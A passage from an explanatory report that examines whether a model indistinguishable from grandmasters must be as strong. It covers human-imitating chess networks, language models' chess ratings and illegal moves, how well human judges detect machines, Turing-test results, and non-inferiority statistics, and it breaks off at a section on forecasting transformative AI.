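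Later networks have narrowed this gap. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose internal structure follows the geometry of the chessboard, trained on games that the engine Leela Chess Zero played against itself. Without search, it was rated 2466, compared with 2299 on the same scale for Ruoss and colleagues' network, and it used about a third as much computation per move.

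Language models can make similar gains. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes QUEEN, a model that repeatedly learned from the results of search. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds, on a scale based on Lichess ratings. Almost all of the improvement came after the model began to learn from search. The ratings are approximate because each tested model played only 32 games.

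### Maia-3 and the strongest human players

Monroe and colleagues also trained their type of network to imitate people, using Lichess blitz games played between January 2023 and July 2025. The resulting model, Maia-3, matched 57.1% of human moves on the test positions from the Allie study, compared with 55.9% for Allie with search, although Maia-3 doesn't search and has fewer than a quarter of Allie's parameters. Its improvement over earlier models without search was largest for highly rated players, at up to five percentage points.

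So a better network can learn some of what search used to provide. Enlarging the network also helped several times more with strong players than with weak ones, which gives some reason to expect further progress. Monroe and colleagues tested how well Maia-3 predicts moves, but they tested playing strength only for the engine networks. Maia-3's rating may be higher than Allie's without search, but the earlier results show that we can't tell from how accurately it matches moves.

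Carlson examined how well Maia-3 imitates players rated above 2500 on Lichess. His system, Matilda, takes Maia-3's 16 most likely moves and revises their probabilities using Stockfish's evaluation of each one. For players rated 3000 or higher, this raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 61.1% to 68.2%. A version trained on the same kind of data without Stockfish's evaluations barely improved on Maia-3, so the gain did not come just from training on more games by strong players.

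The evaluations helped most where Maia-3's top-ranked move was a tactical mistake, at least a pawn worse than the best alternative. Such positions made up about 5% of the decisions in Carlson's main comparison of players rated above 2800, or roughly two in a 40-move game. The players avoided the mistake 69% of the time, and those rated above 3000 did so 83% of the time. A program that always played Maia-3's top-ranked move would make the mistake every time. Not every such mistake loses the game, particularly if one side is already far ahead, but two extra chances to go wrong per game could account for a large difference in rating. In Keren's experiments, one well-chosen move per game was worth about 150 points.

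Imitating grandmasters is also difficult because there are few of them to learn from. Maia-3's training gave equal weight to each rating band, and all games with an average rating above 2600 shared a single band. Within that band, nothing in training pushed the model to distinguish a 2700-rated player from a 3200-rated one. In one middlegame position, Carlson found that raising both players' ratings to 3200 cut the probability of Maia-3's most likely move from 65% to 27%, a change he considers too large for the training data to justify.

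Many of the highest-rated Lichess accounts aren't human. Known programs and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules made 59% to 77% of the moves in Carlson's data for ratings of 2900 to 3000, and an even larger share above 3000, before he removed them. A model trained on these games without such a filter would partly be copying engines, which might explain any grandmaster-level results.

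None of these studies reports a model that reached grandmaster level by only imitating human play. The programs with the best results either used search or learned from an engine. Maia-3 is the most promising candidate, and a larger model trained on carefully selected grandmaster games might do better, but no published result shows whether either can reach that level.

### What move matching leaves out

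Two models can have the same move-matching accuracy even if an ideal judge would find one much easier to tell from a human. Where people split 60–40 between two moves, a model that predicts 60–40 and another that predicts 99–1 will both match the human move 60% of the time. The first copies human play perfectly, but the second has a KL divergence of about 1.2 nats from it, more than 150 times the maximum for a k-performance of 250.

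Accuracy is also measured on positions that people reached, so it misses any compounding of errors in the model's own games. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) add that accuracy penalises natural variation and doesn't measure whether behaviour is consistent over time. They adapted an earlier version of Maia to imitate 16 world champions. Adding search lowered its matching accuracy but brought its overall style closer to the champions', as measured by the distance between probability distributions.

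For these reasons, the weakness of Maia and Allie does not refute the mathematical bound on playing strength, which depends on k-performance. None of the studies measured k-performance, but two reported average loss, which is more closely related to k-performance than accuracy is.

The entropy of human play adds the same amount to the loss of every model tested on the same moves, so a model's divergence from human play is at least the difference between its loss and that of any better model. In Jacob and colleagues' experiment, the 1900 network without search had a loss of 1.440, and the best version with search had 1.418. The network without search was therefore at least 0.022 nats per move from the players it copied. If each move gives about as much evidence when the network is playing, an ideal judge would need at most about 80 moves, or two games, to identify it.

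The minimum divergence of 0.022 nats per move adds up to 0.88 nats over a 40-move game. By the same kind of calculation as before, a network with no more divergence than this could be up to about 530 rating points weaker than the humans it copies.

The same figures give the clearest evidence that closeness to human play does not determine strength. With c at 1, the version of Maia with search had a loss of 1.443, which is the same as the unaided network's 1.440 within the margin of error. The two programs were equally far from human play by this measure, but one was about 430 rating points stronger. In Go, the corresponding losses were 1.391 and 1.388, and the difference in strength was about 500 points. (The losses with search come from a smoothed version of the program's choices, so they may not describe its actual play exactly.)

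Carlson's results allow the same calculation for much stronger players. They come from a version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters, which predicts moves slightly worse than the largest version.

| Lichess rating of the players | Maia-3's loss | Matilda's loss | Maia-3's minimum divergence (nats) | Most moves an ideal judge would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2500 and above | 1.098 | 1.070 | 0.028 | about 63 |
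| 2800 and above | 1.150 | 1.066 | 0.084 | about 21 |
| 3000 and above | 1.165 | 0.910 | 0.255 | about 7 |

The last column again assumes that the evidence is similar no matter who is playing, and this assumption becomes less reliable as the divergence grows. Matilda's input includes how much time the players had, while Maia-3's does not, and Maia-3 was trained only on blitz games. About a quarter of the moves in the bottom row come from slower games, so that row probably exaggerates the difference.

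For players rated 2800 and above, this version of Maia-3 has at least 12 times the divergence that a k-performance of 250 allows. If the judge is ideal, the model doesn't meet the condition in Barnett and Besiroglu's example, so a poor result in games against grandmasters would not contradict the mathematics.

The condition is easier to meet with a human judge, because the model's play can differ much more from a human's without the judge noticing. If an ideal judge would need only 25 moves to tell them apart, as in Convergence Analysis' example, the bound on results is too loose to guarantee anything close to grandmaster strength.

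## How general language models play chess

General language models learn from text that includes records of chess games, but their developers don't build them to win at chess. This makes them a natural test of whether expert-looking play early in a game predicts strength over the whole game. So far, early play has predicted overall strength poorly. Recent models lose very little in well-known opening positions, yet two leading models tested in October 2026 were rated more than 500 points below the median grandmaster.

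### GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and Chess-GPT

In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues a given text instead of holding a conversation. If the text is the record of an unfinished game, the continuation is the next move. Slatton (2023) estimated the model's rating at about 1800, because it readily beat Stockfish at a level rated 1700 and lost respectably at a level rated 2000. Mathieu Acher's *Debunking the Chessboard* used hundreds of games to estimate a rating of about 1750, and found illegal moves in 16% of games.

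OpenAI's chat models did much worse. Slatton had tried to get GPT-4 to play at a rating of about 1000, but it lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead. Nicholas Carlini, a casual player, lost to GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct but found that GPT-4 couldn't finish a game without making illegal moves. In *A chess game against GPT-4*, the model missed one early tactic but otherwise played reasonably until about move 30. It then proposed three illegal king moves in a row.

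The chat models' failures did not come from a lack of chess in their training data. According to an OpenAI paper quoted by Willison (2024), GPT-4's data included game records, but only of players rated 1800 or higher. If GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from a similar collection, it played no better than the weakest players in that collection. Willison also describes experiments in which a model played much better when given three examples of positions and valid moves. A rating therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and might change with another prompt.

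Karvonen, in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, studied a much smaller model in early 2024. Chess-GPT has 50 million parameters and learned only to predict the next character in written game records, without being given a board or the rules. After one day of training, it played at a rating of about 1300, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. After a few more days, its rating reached 1500.

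Karvonen then looked for a representation of the board inside the network using a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the network's internal activity. In the best case, the probe correctly identified the contents of 99.2% of squares, compared with about 71% for an untrained network. In a sample of 100 Chess-GPT games, every one differed from all the training games by the tenth move, so the model was not replaying stored games.

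A second probe could distinguish players rated below 1516 from players rated above 2029 with 89% accuracy, compared with 66% for an untrained network. The network therefore seems to estimate the players' strength, which helps it predict their moves. This may also make its own play depend on the game so far, so that it blunders more when the record is already full of blunders.

One version of Chess-GPT learned from games in which the Stockfish engine, nominally rated 3200, always played White. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) estimated the model's strength as White at 2000, well below Stockfish's. The model lost every game as Black, which brought its overall rating down to 1301. A judge who saw only its games as White would have overestimated it by about 700 points.

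### Ratings and illegal moves in 2026

Public tournaments between language models began in August 2025 with an exhibition on Kaggle Game Arena, a platform where models play games against each other. According to Chessdom, OpenAI's o3 won, and the other entrants included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Opus. The event was a knockout with at most four games per match (Take Take Take, *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*), so it revealed little about playing strength.

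*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger competition between 11 models available in February 2026. Each pair played 40 games. The models received the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves and no tools. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with a rating of 1325, followed by Gemini 3 Flash Preview with 1297, o3 with 1009 and GPT-5.2 with 933. These ratings can't be compared with human ones, because the scale gives the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, a rating of 0.

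In October 2026, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 on a scale based on Lichess ratings, on which the median grandmaster has 2730. By the Elo formula, Gemini would score about 4.5 points in 100 games against that grandmaster. The sample was small, partly because a game with GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15.

A public list, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, covers newer models. The setting in brackets is how much the model reasons before it answers.

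| Model | Date on the list | Rating | Games | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | October 2026 | 2124 | 6 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (medium) | February 2026 | 2037 | 60 | 99.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (medium) | October 2026 | 2025 | 36 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 1996 | 61 | 99.5% |

Argon's high setting ranks fifth on the list, but with only six games played, its true rating could be anywhere from about 1850 to 2400. Ratings for slow games on Lichess also differ from the blitz ratings used for the grandmaster figure. Even so, the better-measured models in the table play at around 2000, which is strong club level.

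General language models have improved rapidly at chess. In tests from the time of GPT-4o, Saplin found that chat models won no games against a program that chose legal moves at random, even though the models could ask for a list of the legal moves.

Illegal moves are now rare, but they can still help distinguish a model from a grandmaster. GPT-6 Astra makes legal moves 99.5% of the time, so it attempts about one illegal move in every 200, while a grandmaster almost never attempts one. A judge who saw every attempt could therefore identify Astra after about 200 moves on average, even if it otherwise imitated grandmasters perfectly. That is fewer than the 250 moves in Barnett and Besiroglu's example. But when a test lets the model try again after an illegal move, as Game Arena does, the finished record contains only legal moves, so the judge can't use this evidence.

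Some apparent illegal moves are only formatting errors. *ChessArena* (2025) counted the two separately and found that when o3 was not given a list of legal moves, 51.1% of its answers had an invalid format and 1.6% were illegal moves. Formatting errors would identify a program just as quickly as illegal moves would, but they are weak evidence of how well it understands chess.

### Answering at once, reasoning at length and using an engine

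GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and Chess-GPT give a move immediately, as imitation models without search do. Reasoning models first write out long reasoning, where they can compare moves and check whether they are legal. This is closer to Maia with search than to pure imitation, so a reasoning model's rating doesn't show how strong a player can become just by copying games.

Reasoning also makes the quality of play depend on how many tokens (the units of text that models process) are available. In *LLMs and path autonomy*, Sereda describes two games between GPT-5.5 and Claude in which a single move took up to about 25,000 tokens. Partway through the second game, GPT-5.5 used up its allocation, made random moves from then on, and lost. A judge could not have predicted this from the model's earlier moves.

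A language model connected to a chess engine is a different kind of system. QUEEN, which reached a rating of 2697, combines a small language model with a network from the engine Leela Chess Zero. When its developers trained an early version without that network, the rating fell from 1782 to 514, the same rating as a model that lost every game. If a language model can run a full engine, its results mainly reflect the engine's strength.

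### From familiar openings to new positions

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests models on positions they can't have memorised. A program plays six random moves for each side, and Stockfish continues from there at a randomly chosen strength. The benchmark consists of 100 positions from these games, each with a single best move that the player missed. It leaves out most positions where the best move is an obvious capture.

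When Epoch published the benchmark in December 2025, the best model solved less than 40% of the puzzles. A new version followed in October 2026, after an outside audit, and Epoch describes the scores as broadly similar.

Epoch also gave five people 20 puzzles each. The two top scorers, rated 2400 and 2035, both solved 75%, while a player rated 2265 solved 50%. With 20 puzzles, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so a small set of single moves is a poor measure of a person's strength as well.

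Newer models do well in less selective tests. On 1,000 positions from human games, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* found that Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided a mistake 89.0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 86.8%. The paper counts a move as a mistake if it lowers the expected win rate by at least ten percentage points. If these positions are typical, each model would make about four or five mistakes in a 40-move game. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, both avoided a mistake on the first move about 82% of the time, but predicted a full line of play without mistakes only about two thirds of the time.

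Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, compared familiar and unfamiliar positions directly. They used 500 positions of each of three types:

- well-known positions, which occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games
- positions after ten random legal moves by each side
- positions with the pieces placed at random, most of which would never arise in a real game.

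The table shows how much the models' moves lost on average, in pawns, compared with Stockfish's choice. An illegal move counts as a loss of ten pawns. (Some of the GPT-5 figures are calculated from the percentages that Pleiss and colleagues report.)

| Model | Well-known positions | After random moves | Pieces placed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.14 | 2.07 | 7.29 |
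| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 0.35 | 4.34 | 8.30 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.51 | 4.93 | 8.46 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.12 | 0.72 | 2.99 |

Gemini's share of illegal moves rose from 0.2% in well-known positions to 8.2% after random moves and 51.6% when the pieces were placed at random. Pleiss and colleagues regard this as their strongest evidence that the models fail to generalise, because the rules are the same in every position. Claude's shares were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%, but formatting errors account for nearly half of the total.

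The increase in pawns lost is harder to interpret, because unfamiliar positions may also be more difficult. Leela Chess Zero, which learned without human games, lost about 0.04 pawns per move in its best category and 0.54 in its worst. Pleiss and colleagues had no human players for comparison either. An ordinary middlegame is less strange than a position after 20 random moves, so the decline within a normal game is probably smaller than in the table.

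Reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss after random moves from 4.93 pawns to 0.72. That is still about six times its loss in well-known positions, and the model used more than three times as many tokens per move.

In complete games, at least the weaker models also play worse later on. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that models were nearly equal in the opening and diverged in the middlegame. This alone is weak evidence, because games start level and mistakes accumulate, so a model that made them at a constant rate would also fall behind gradually.

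In games where a model needed many retries after illegal moves, only about 10–20% of the retries came in the first half, whereas an even spread would put half of them there. A common error was leaving the king in check. The best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, so this pattern is weak evidence about the strongest models.

There is also evidence against a sharp decline. Acher found that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct could play legal games from strange openings. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues started games from 20 different openings, the ranking barely changed, but these openings were popular and consisted of only one move by each side. Recall alone can't explain a rating of 2000, since most games soon leave known positions and the model has to play the rest at a reasonable level.

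### What a decline means for the 250-move threshold

If a model's play becomes less like a grandmaster's as the game goes on, the number of moves a judge needs to tell them apart depends on which moves the judge sees. Suppose the model's first 15 moves are always indistinguishable from a grandmaster's, and each later move gives an ideal judge 0.05 nats of evidence. The table shows the results of the sequential test at 90% confidence.

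| Moves shown from the start of each game | Moves that provide evidence | Average moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 17 | 2 | about 300 |
| 20 | 5 | about 140 |
| 40 | 25 | about 56 |

The same model, with the same playing strength, passes the 250-move threshold if the judge sees only the first 17 moves of each game but falls far short if the judge sees all 40. A threshold that counts every move as an equal sample therefore needs a rule for which part of the game the moves come from. The limit on expected score avoids this problem if the judge sees complete games, because it depends only on the total evidence per game.

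A judge also learns less from additional games when a model repeats its openings, because seeing the same opening again gives no new evidence of how well the model plays. In Sereda's test, the first ten moves were the same in both games, and the models in Game Arena all favoured the Sicilian Defence. The repetition might still reveal that the player is a model, since grandmasters usually vary their openings.

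## How well human judges tell machines from people

The judge in Barnett and Besiroglu's example is a grandmaster, and people miss much of the evidence in a game, so the 250 moves can't be used directly in the bound for an ideal judge. If a grandmaster needs even three times as many moves as an ideal judge, it is mathematically possible for a model to keep the grandmaster in doubt for 250 moves and still lose every game.

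### Slow updating and partial attention

Barnett and Besiroglu offer two models of an imperfect judge. In one, the judge considers every move but draws too weak a conclusion from it. An ideal judge adds the evidence from each move to the running total in full, while this judge first divides it by a slowdown factor, s:

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(Bayes factor) / s

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the observed moves are from one player than from the other.

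In the other model, the judge uses some of the evidence perfectly and overlooks the rest. In Barnett and Besiroglu's example, a person compares a painting with a computer-generated image by looking for visible flaws, although an ideal judge might be able to tell them apart by a single pixel. Convergence Analysis describes a chess judge who can take in only the most recent 10% of the moves. A judge who notices a fraction a of the evidence has a slowdown factor of 1/a.

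Both models divide the average evidence per move by s. By the sequential test formula, this multiplies k-performance by s:

k for the human judge ≈ s × k for the ideal judge

The two models give the same average but describe different kinds of judge. With a slowdown factor of 10, the slow judge claims 90% confidence only when the true odds reach 9^10, or about 3.5 billion to 1. This judge is almost never wrong, but needs about 12.5 times as many moves as the ideal judge. The inattentive judge needs ten times as many and is wrong one time in ten. Practice should help the slow judge more, because someone who learns that all their cautious verdicts were right can stop sooner, while an inattentive judge doesn't learn from feedback what to look for.

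Neither model covers a judge with mistaken ideas about how machines behave. Such a judge may become more confident of the wrong answer as evidence accumulates, and no slowdown factor can describe that.

### From 250 moves to 25

In Convergence Analysis' example, a slowdown factor of 10 turns an ideal judge's 25 moves into 250 for a human judge. With an ideal k-performance of 25, the divergence is 1.758/25, or 0.070 nats per move, which adds up to 2.8 nats over 40 moves. Pinsker's inequality then gives

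TV ≤ √(2.8 / 2) ≈ 1.18

Total variation distance can never exceed 1, so this limit rules nothing out. An exact calculation leads to the same conclusion. If a grandmaster wins half the games against an opponent and loses the rest, the results of a model that loses every game provide only ln 2, or 0.69, nats of evidence per game. With 2.8 nats available, the model could lose every game even to opponents whom the grandmaster beats 94% of the time.

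The guarantee fails at factors well below 10. If a human judge needs 250 moves, the model could lose every game against players as strong as the grandmaster at any factor above about 2.5, or above about 5 if half of the grandmaster's games are draws.

### Whether grandmasters notice what decides games

A defender of the argument can reply that grandmasters are more likely to overlook some kinds of evidence than others. They have spent their lives learning to recognise bad moves, so they may miss a program's harmless habits but notice the mistakes that lose it points. The slowdown factor could then be 10 for evidence in general but close to 1 for evidence of weakness.

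This reply is plausible. Suppose that a grandmaster notices every sign of weakness and nothing else. A model that goes undetected for 250 moves can then show at most 0.0070 nats of weakness per move, the same limit as for an ideal judge with a k-performance of 250. This is the earlier bound, which still allows a shortfall of about 300 rating points, so the reply doesn't establish grandmaster strength even if it is completely right.

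An experiment could test the reply by having grandmasters judge two programs that match human play equally closely but differ in strength. Two of Jacob and colleagues' versions of Maia would be suitable, since they had the same loss on human moves but were about 430 rating points apart. If the reply is right, the judges should need far fewer moves to identify the program whose strength is further from that of the people it copies.

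Comments from people who played Allie suggest that players can notice an opponent's weakness without taking it as a sign of a machine. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, one opponent rated 1940 called the version that drew moves from its probabilities very close to human-like, but said it seemed to be the weaker player by quite a bit. Another, rated 1640, said that it got weaker as it was losing, "just like a human".

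These players were not grandmasters, they knew they were facing a program, and they compared it with people in general. The question put to the judge matters a great deal, because a judge deciding whether a player is human may excuse weak moves that should count as evidence against the player being a grandmaster.

### Estimates of the slowdown factor

Barnett and Besiroglu had no measurements of the factor, so they asked Epoch staff to estimate it for judges of text and averaged the answers. The resulting distribution has a median of about 53. Its 85th percentile, 289.05, is nearly 30 times its 15th percentile, 9.85.

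Liu derived a lower estimate from "Human or Not?", an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023), in *Human or Not?*, report that more than 1.5 million people played it in a month. Liu's calculation has four steps:

1. Each side usually sent four or five short messages, or about 30 to 50 tokens in all.
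2. Players guessed correctly 60% to 70% of the time. Liu treats this as odds of between 6 to 4 and 7 to 3, which correspond to 0.41 and 0.85 nats of evidence.
3. Dividing the evidence by the number of tokens gives roughly 0.01 to 0.03 nats per token for a human judge.
4. A scaling law, which predicts a model's loss from the computation used in training, puts GPT-4's divergence from human text at about 0.14 nats per token. This is what an ideal judge would gain, and dividing it by the human figures gives a factor of 5 to 14.

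The second step is doubtful because accuracy doesn't directly measure average evidence. A player's evidence is strong in some chats and misleading in others, and correct guesses are partly luck. *Human or Not?* players also leaned toward answering "human". *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports that they were right 73% of the time with human partners and 60% with bots. If the evidence is roughly normally distributed, these two rates imply about 0.37 nats per chat, and the factor becomes 11 to 19.

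The fourth step is even weaker. The scaling law describes how well models predict internet text, but the bots were several different models instructed to act like people. Their messages may have differed from human chat by much more than 0.14 nats per token, which would make the factor higher. The players were also members of the public who could question their partners, so we can infer little from their guesses about grandmasters reading chess moves.

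The game provides evidence about the two models of the judge. A slow judge divides all the evidence by the same number, but this never changes which answer the evidence favours. When the game forces a guess at the end, a slow judge is therefore exactly as accurate as an ideal one. On Liu's figures, an ideal judge would be right about 93% to 97% of the time, so the players must have missed or misread most of the evidence.

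The table applies these estimates to a human judge who needs 250 moves. The last column shows how long, in moves, the model would have to keep that judge in doubt to restore the bound of about 310 rating points.

| Slowdown factor | Origin | Moves an ideal judge needs | Evidence per 40-move game (nats) | Moves needed to restore the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Liu, low | 50 | 1.4 | 1,250 |
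| 10 | Convergence Analysis' example | 25 | 2.8 | 2,500 |
| 14 | Liu, high | 18 | 3.9 | 3,500 |
| 53 | Epoch staff, median | 5 | 15 | 13,250 |
| 289 | Epoch staff, 85th percentile | fewer than 1 | 81 | 72,250 |

The bottom row cannot describe real chess, because a judge needs at least one move to reach a verdict. A grandmaster would surely notice a program that could be identified so quickly. The factor is probably smaller for obvious differences and larger for subtle ones.

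Barnett and Besiroglu predict instead that the factor is constant, and they propose an experiment that would both measure it and test this prediction. Volunteers would read texts word by word and stop when they were 90% confident in their judgment. They would be rewarded for speed and for being right about 90% of the time. Once the volunteers had practiced extensively, the researchers would compare the number of words they needed with the number an ideal judge would need, using texts from several sources.

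Liu objects that nobody can calculate the ideal judge's result if one of the sources is human. A person might write "technically fork", and if that phrase never occurs in the available texts, nobody can reliably give it a probability. He suggests using two language models instead, perhaps the same model at two temperatures, because their probabilities are known exactly. Volunteers could pay a little play money for each additional character and then bet on the source, which would encourage them to stop at the right level of confidence.

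The same approach would suit chess. An imitation model gives an exact probability for every legal move at each of two settings, so researchers could calculate the ideal judge's k-performance and compare it with a grandmaster's.

### People judging conversations

Turing tests with language models show how much the result depends on the judges and what they look for. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for research participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

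Some models received a "persona" prompt, which told them to act as an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI system as the human.

| System | Students | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
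| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human 36% of the time without the persona prompt and 73% of the time with it, although the model's abilities were the same in both cases.

GPT-4.5's 73% also shows that it was statistically distinguishable from people. An interrogator who reversed every verdict would have identified the machine 73% of the time, so the conversations contained evidence that separated the two. The interrogators noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. If people judge this way, showing them more of the conversation may only make them more certain of the wrong answer.

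Few interrogators tested ability. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something strange or tried a known trick for overriding a model's instructions, but few did either. They most often cited writing style as the reason for their verdicts. One interrogator picked a witness as the human because its error "made Witness B feel more human".

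Experience with chatbots didn't reliably help, since neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of them predicted accuracy in both groups. Specialist judges may do better. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* describes the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which programs tried to fool a panel of experts. No program won its grand prize, but the contest ended in 2020, before the current generation of language models, so it doesn't show how experts would do against GPT-4.5.

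### Recognising machines at the chessboard

Turing used chess for an imitation game before he proposed his famous one. According to *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026), the judge in his 1948 version played chess and had to tell from the moves whether the opponent was a machine or a human. The human was to be "a rather poor" player, so passing would have shown that the machine resembled a weak player.

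A judge who plays against the suspect has some control over the positions, but trying to win conflicts with trying to identify the opponent. Hartston (1997), in *Chess*, a newspaper column, observed that it is easy to devise positions that separate computers from people, but that a world champion in a real game mainly wants to win. Gizmodo's *The "chess Turing test"* recounts an early trial in which the German grandmaster Helmut Pfleger unknowingly faced a computer. An accomplice with a hidden radio receiver played its moves. Pfleger won, but the result is better evidence of the computer's strength than of his ability to recognise it.

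In a more controlled comparison, *Turing tests in chess* (Eisma, Koerts and de Winter, 2024) had each of 24 players play eight five-minute games from different starting positions against a person, the engine Maia, a weakened version of Stockfish and Stockfish at full strength. Every opponent took exactly ten seconds per move, so players could not identify the machines by their thinking time. The human opponent was rated only about 1100, according to SR Research's *CASE STUDY* of the experiment. The results therefore concern resemblance to an amateur and can't settle whether a program could pass for a grandmaster.

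In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), Harini S I, Singh and colleagues asked stronger players to watch recorded games. They tested two systems that combine the same language model with the engine Leela Chess Zero. LLAMIA receives the engine's internal representation of the position, while LLAMIA-Verb receives only a description in words. The researchers rewarded both for choosing moves that people had played.

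All the judges were rated at least 1700. To qualify, they had to identify bots correctly in at least 14 of 20 practice clips, and 12 of the 14 candidates did. Each judge then watched ten clips and said which player was the AI. The clips showed five moves by each player from a middlegame or endgame, without clock times.

| | LLAMIA | LLAMIA-Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Human moves matched on a standard test | 53% | 45% |
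| Judges identified the AI | 39% | 72% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Judges could name no clue | 38% | 5% |

The system that matched more human moves was harder to recognise, as one would expect. But the 12 judges saw ten clips each, which gives only 120 verdicts. If about 40 of those concerned LLAMIA, the 39% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so it is consistent with guessing.

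Five moves per player also give a judge very little evidence. With two players to compare, an ideal judge would pick out a model with a k-performance of 25 only about 72% of the time, and one with a k-performance of 250 about 57% of the time. If human judges do no better than chance on such clips, that doesn't show that the model could go undetected for 250 moves.

For LLAMIA-Verb, 65% of the clues judges cited concerned style, such as moves that "felt too consistent" or a player who never made a dubious move. These judges suspected the player who made too few mistakes, so a weaker program might have passed more easily. Success in such a test is therefore no evidence of strength. Zhang and colleagues call for a blind test against humans of similar rating, which would at least stop a difference in strength from serving as a clue.

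### Imitations that satisfied human raters

Language models provide an early example of human ratings not matching tests of ability. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on answers written by ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated the imitations' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, but targeted tests showed that the training had closed little or none of the gap in ability, except on tasks well represented in the training data. The imitations had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its factual accuracy, and the raters often didn't notice that the answers were less accurate.

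Imitation can transfer ability when the examples show more of the work behind an answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 samples prepared with its reasoning model R1, many of which included the reasoning as well as the answer. A model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. So the 2023 result doesn't show that imitations are always inferior. In both cases, though, researchers learned how much ability the imitation had acquired by giving it tests with correct answers.

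### Showing that two players are equally strong

A judge may find no difference between two players because they are equal or because the judge didn't look long enough. Jones and Bergen acknowledge this problem. They count a model as passing unless interrogators pick it as the human significantly less than half the time, so almost any model would pass a test with careless interrogators or very few games. As a check, they included ELIZA, a crude program from the 1960s, and the interrogators recognised it. This shows that the test could detect a program that crude, but it might still miss a smaller difference.

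The students picked LLaMa with the persona as the human in 49 of 108 games, or 45%, which is not significantly below half. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 55%, so the students' true accuracy might have been as high as 64%.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they want to show that a cheaper drug is as good as the standard one. They use a non-inferiority trial, which works as follows:

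1. Before the trial, the researchers set a margin, the largest shortfall they would accept.
2. They calculate how many patients they need to rule out a shortfall of that size.
3. Afterwards, they calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the drugs. They call the new drug non-inferior only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

Having too few patients makes it easy to find no significant difference in an ordinary test, but in a non-inferiority trial it makes the confidence interval too wide for the new drug to pass.

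A Turing test would need about 1,050 judgments of one model to show in this way that interrogators' accuracy is below 55%, if their true accuracy is 50%. Jones and Bergen had at most 254 judgments for any one combination of model and prompt.

For chess, the margin can be a number of rating points. Suppose that a model plays opponents against whom a grandmaster is known to score 0.5. The number of games required is about

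(1.96 + 1.28)² × variance of the score / margin²

The two constants give a 2.5% risk of accepting a model that falls short by the full margin and a 90% chance of accepting one that is equal to the grandmaster.

| Margin (rating points) | Margin (expected score) | Games with no draws | Games if half are draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.26 | 39 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 134 | 67 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 514 | 257 |

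If the grandmaster's expected score also has to be measured in the trial, each player needs about twice as many games.

The 250 moves in the chess example amount to about six games, too few for any margin in the table. Using game results as evidence also takes fewer games than using a human judge. An ideal judge would need a k-performance of about 1,800 to guarantee a shortfall of no more than 100 points from indistinguishability alone. With a slowdown factor of 10, the model would have to keep a grandmaster unsure for about 18,000 moves, or 450 games, whereas a trial based on results could settle the question in 134 games.

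## Using the argument to forecast AI that can do science

Barnett and Besiroglu devised the chess example to explain a method for forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. In the forecast, a scientific paper takes the place of the chess game. They infer that a model is at least as competent as scientists if a trained judge can't tell its papers from theirs. The computation needed to train such a model is then an upper bound on the computation needed for transformative AI.

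### From a game to a paper

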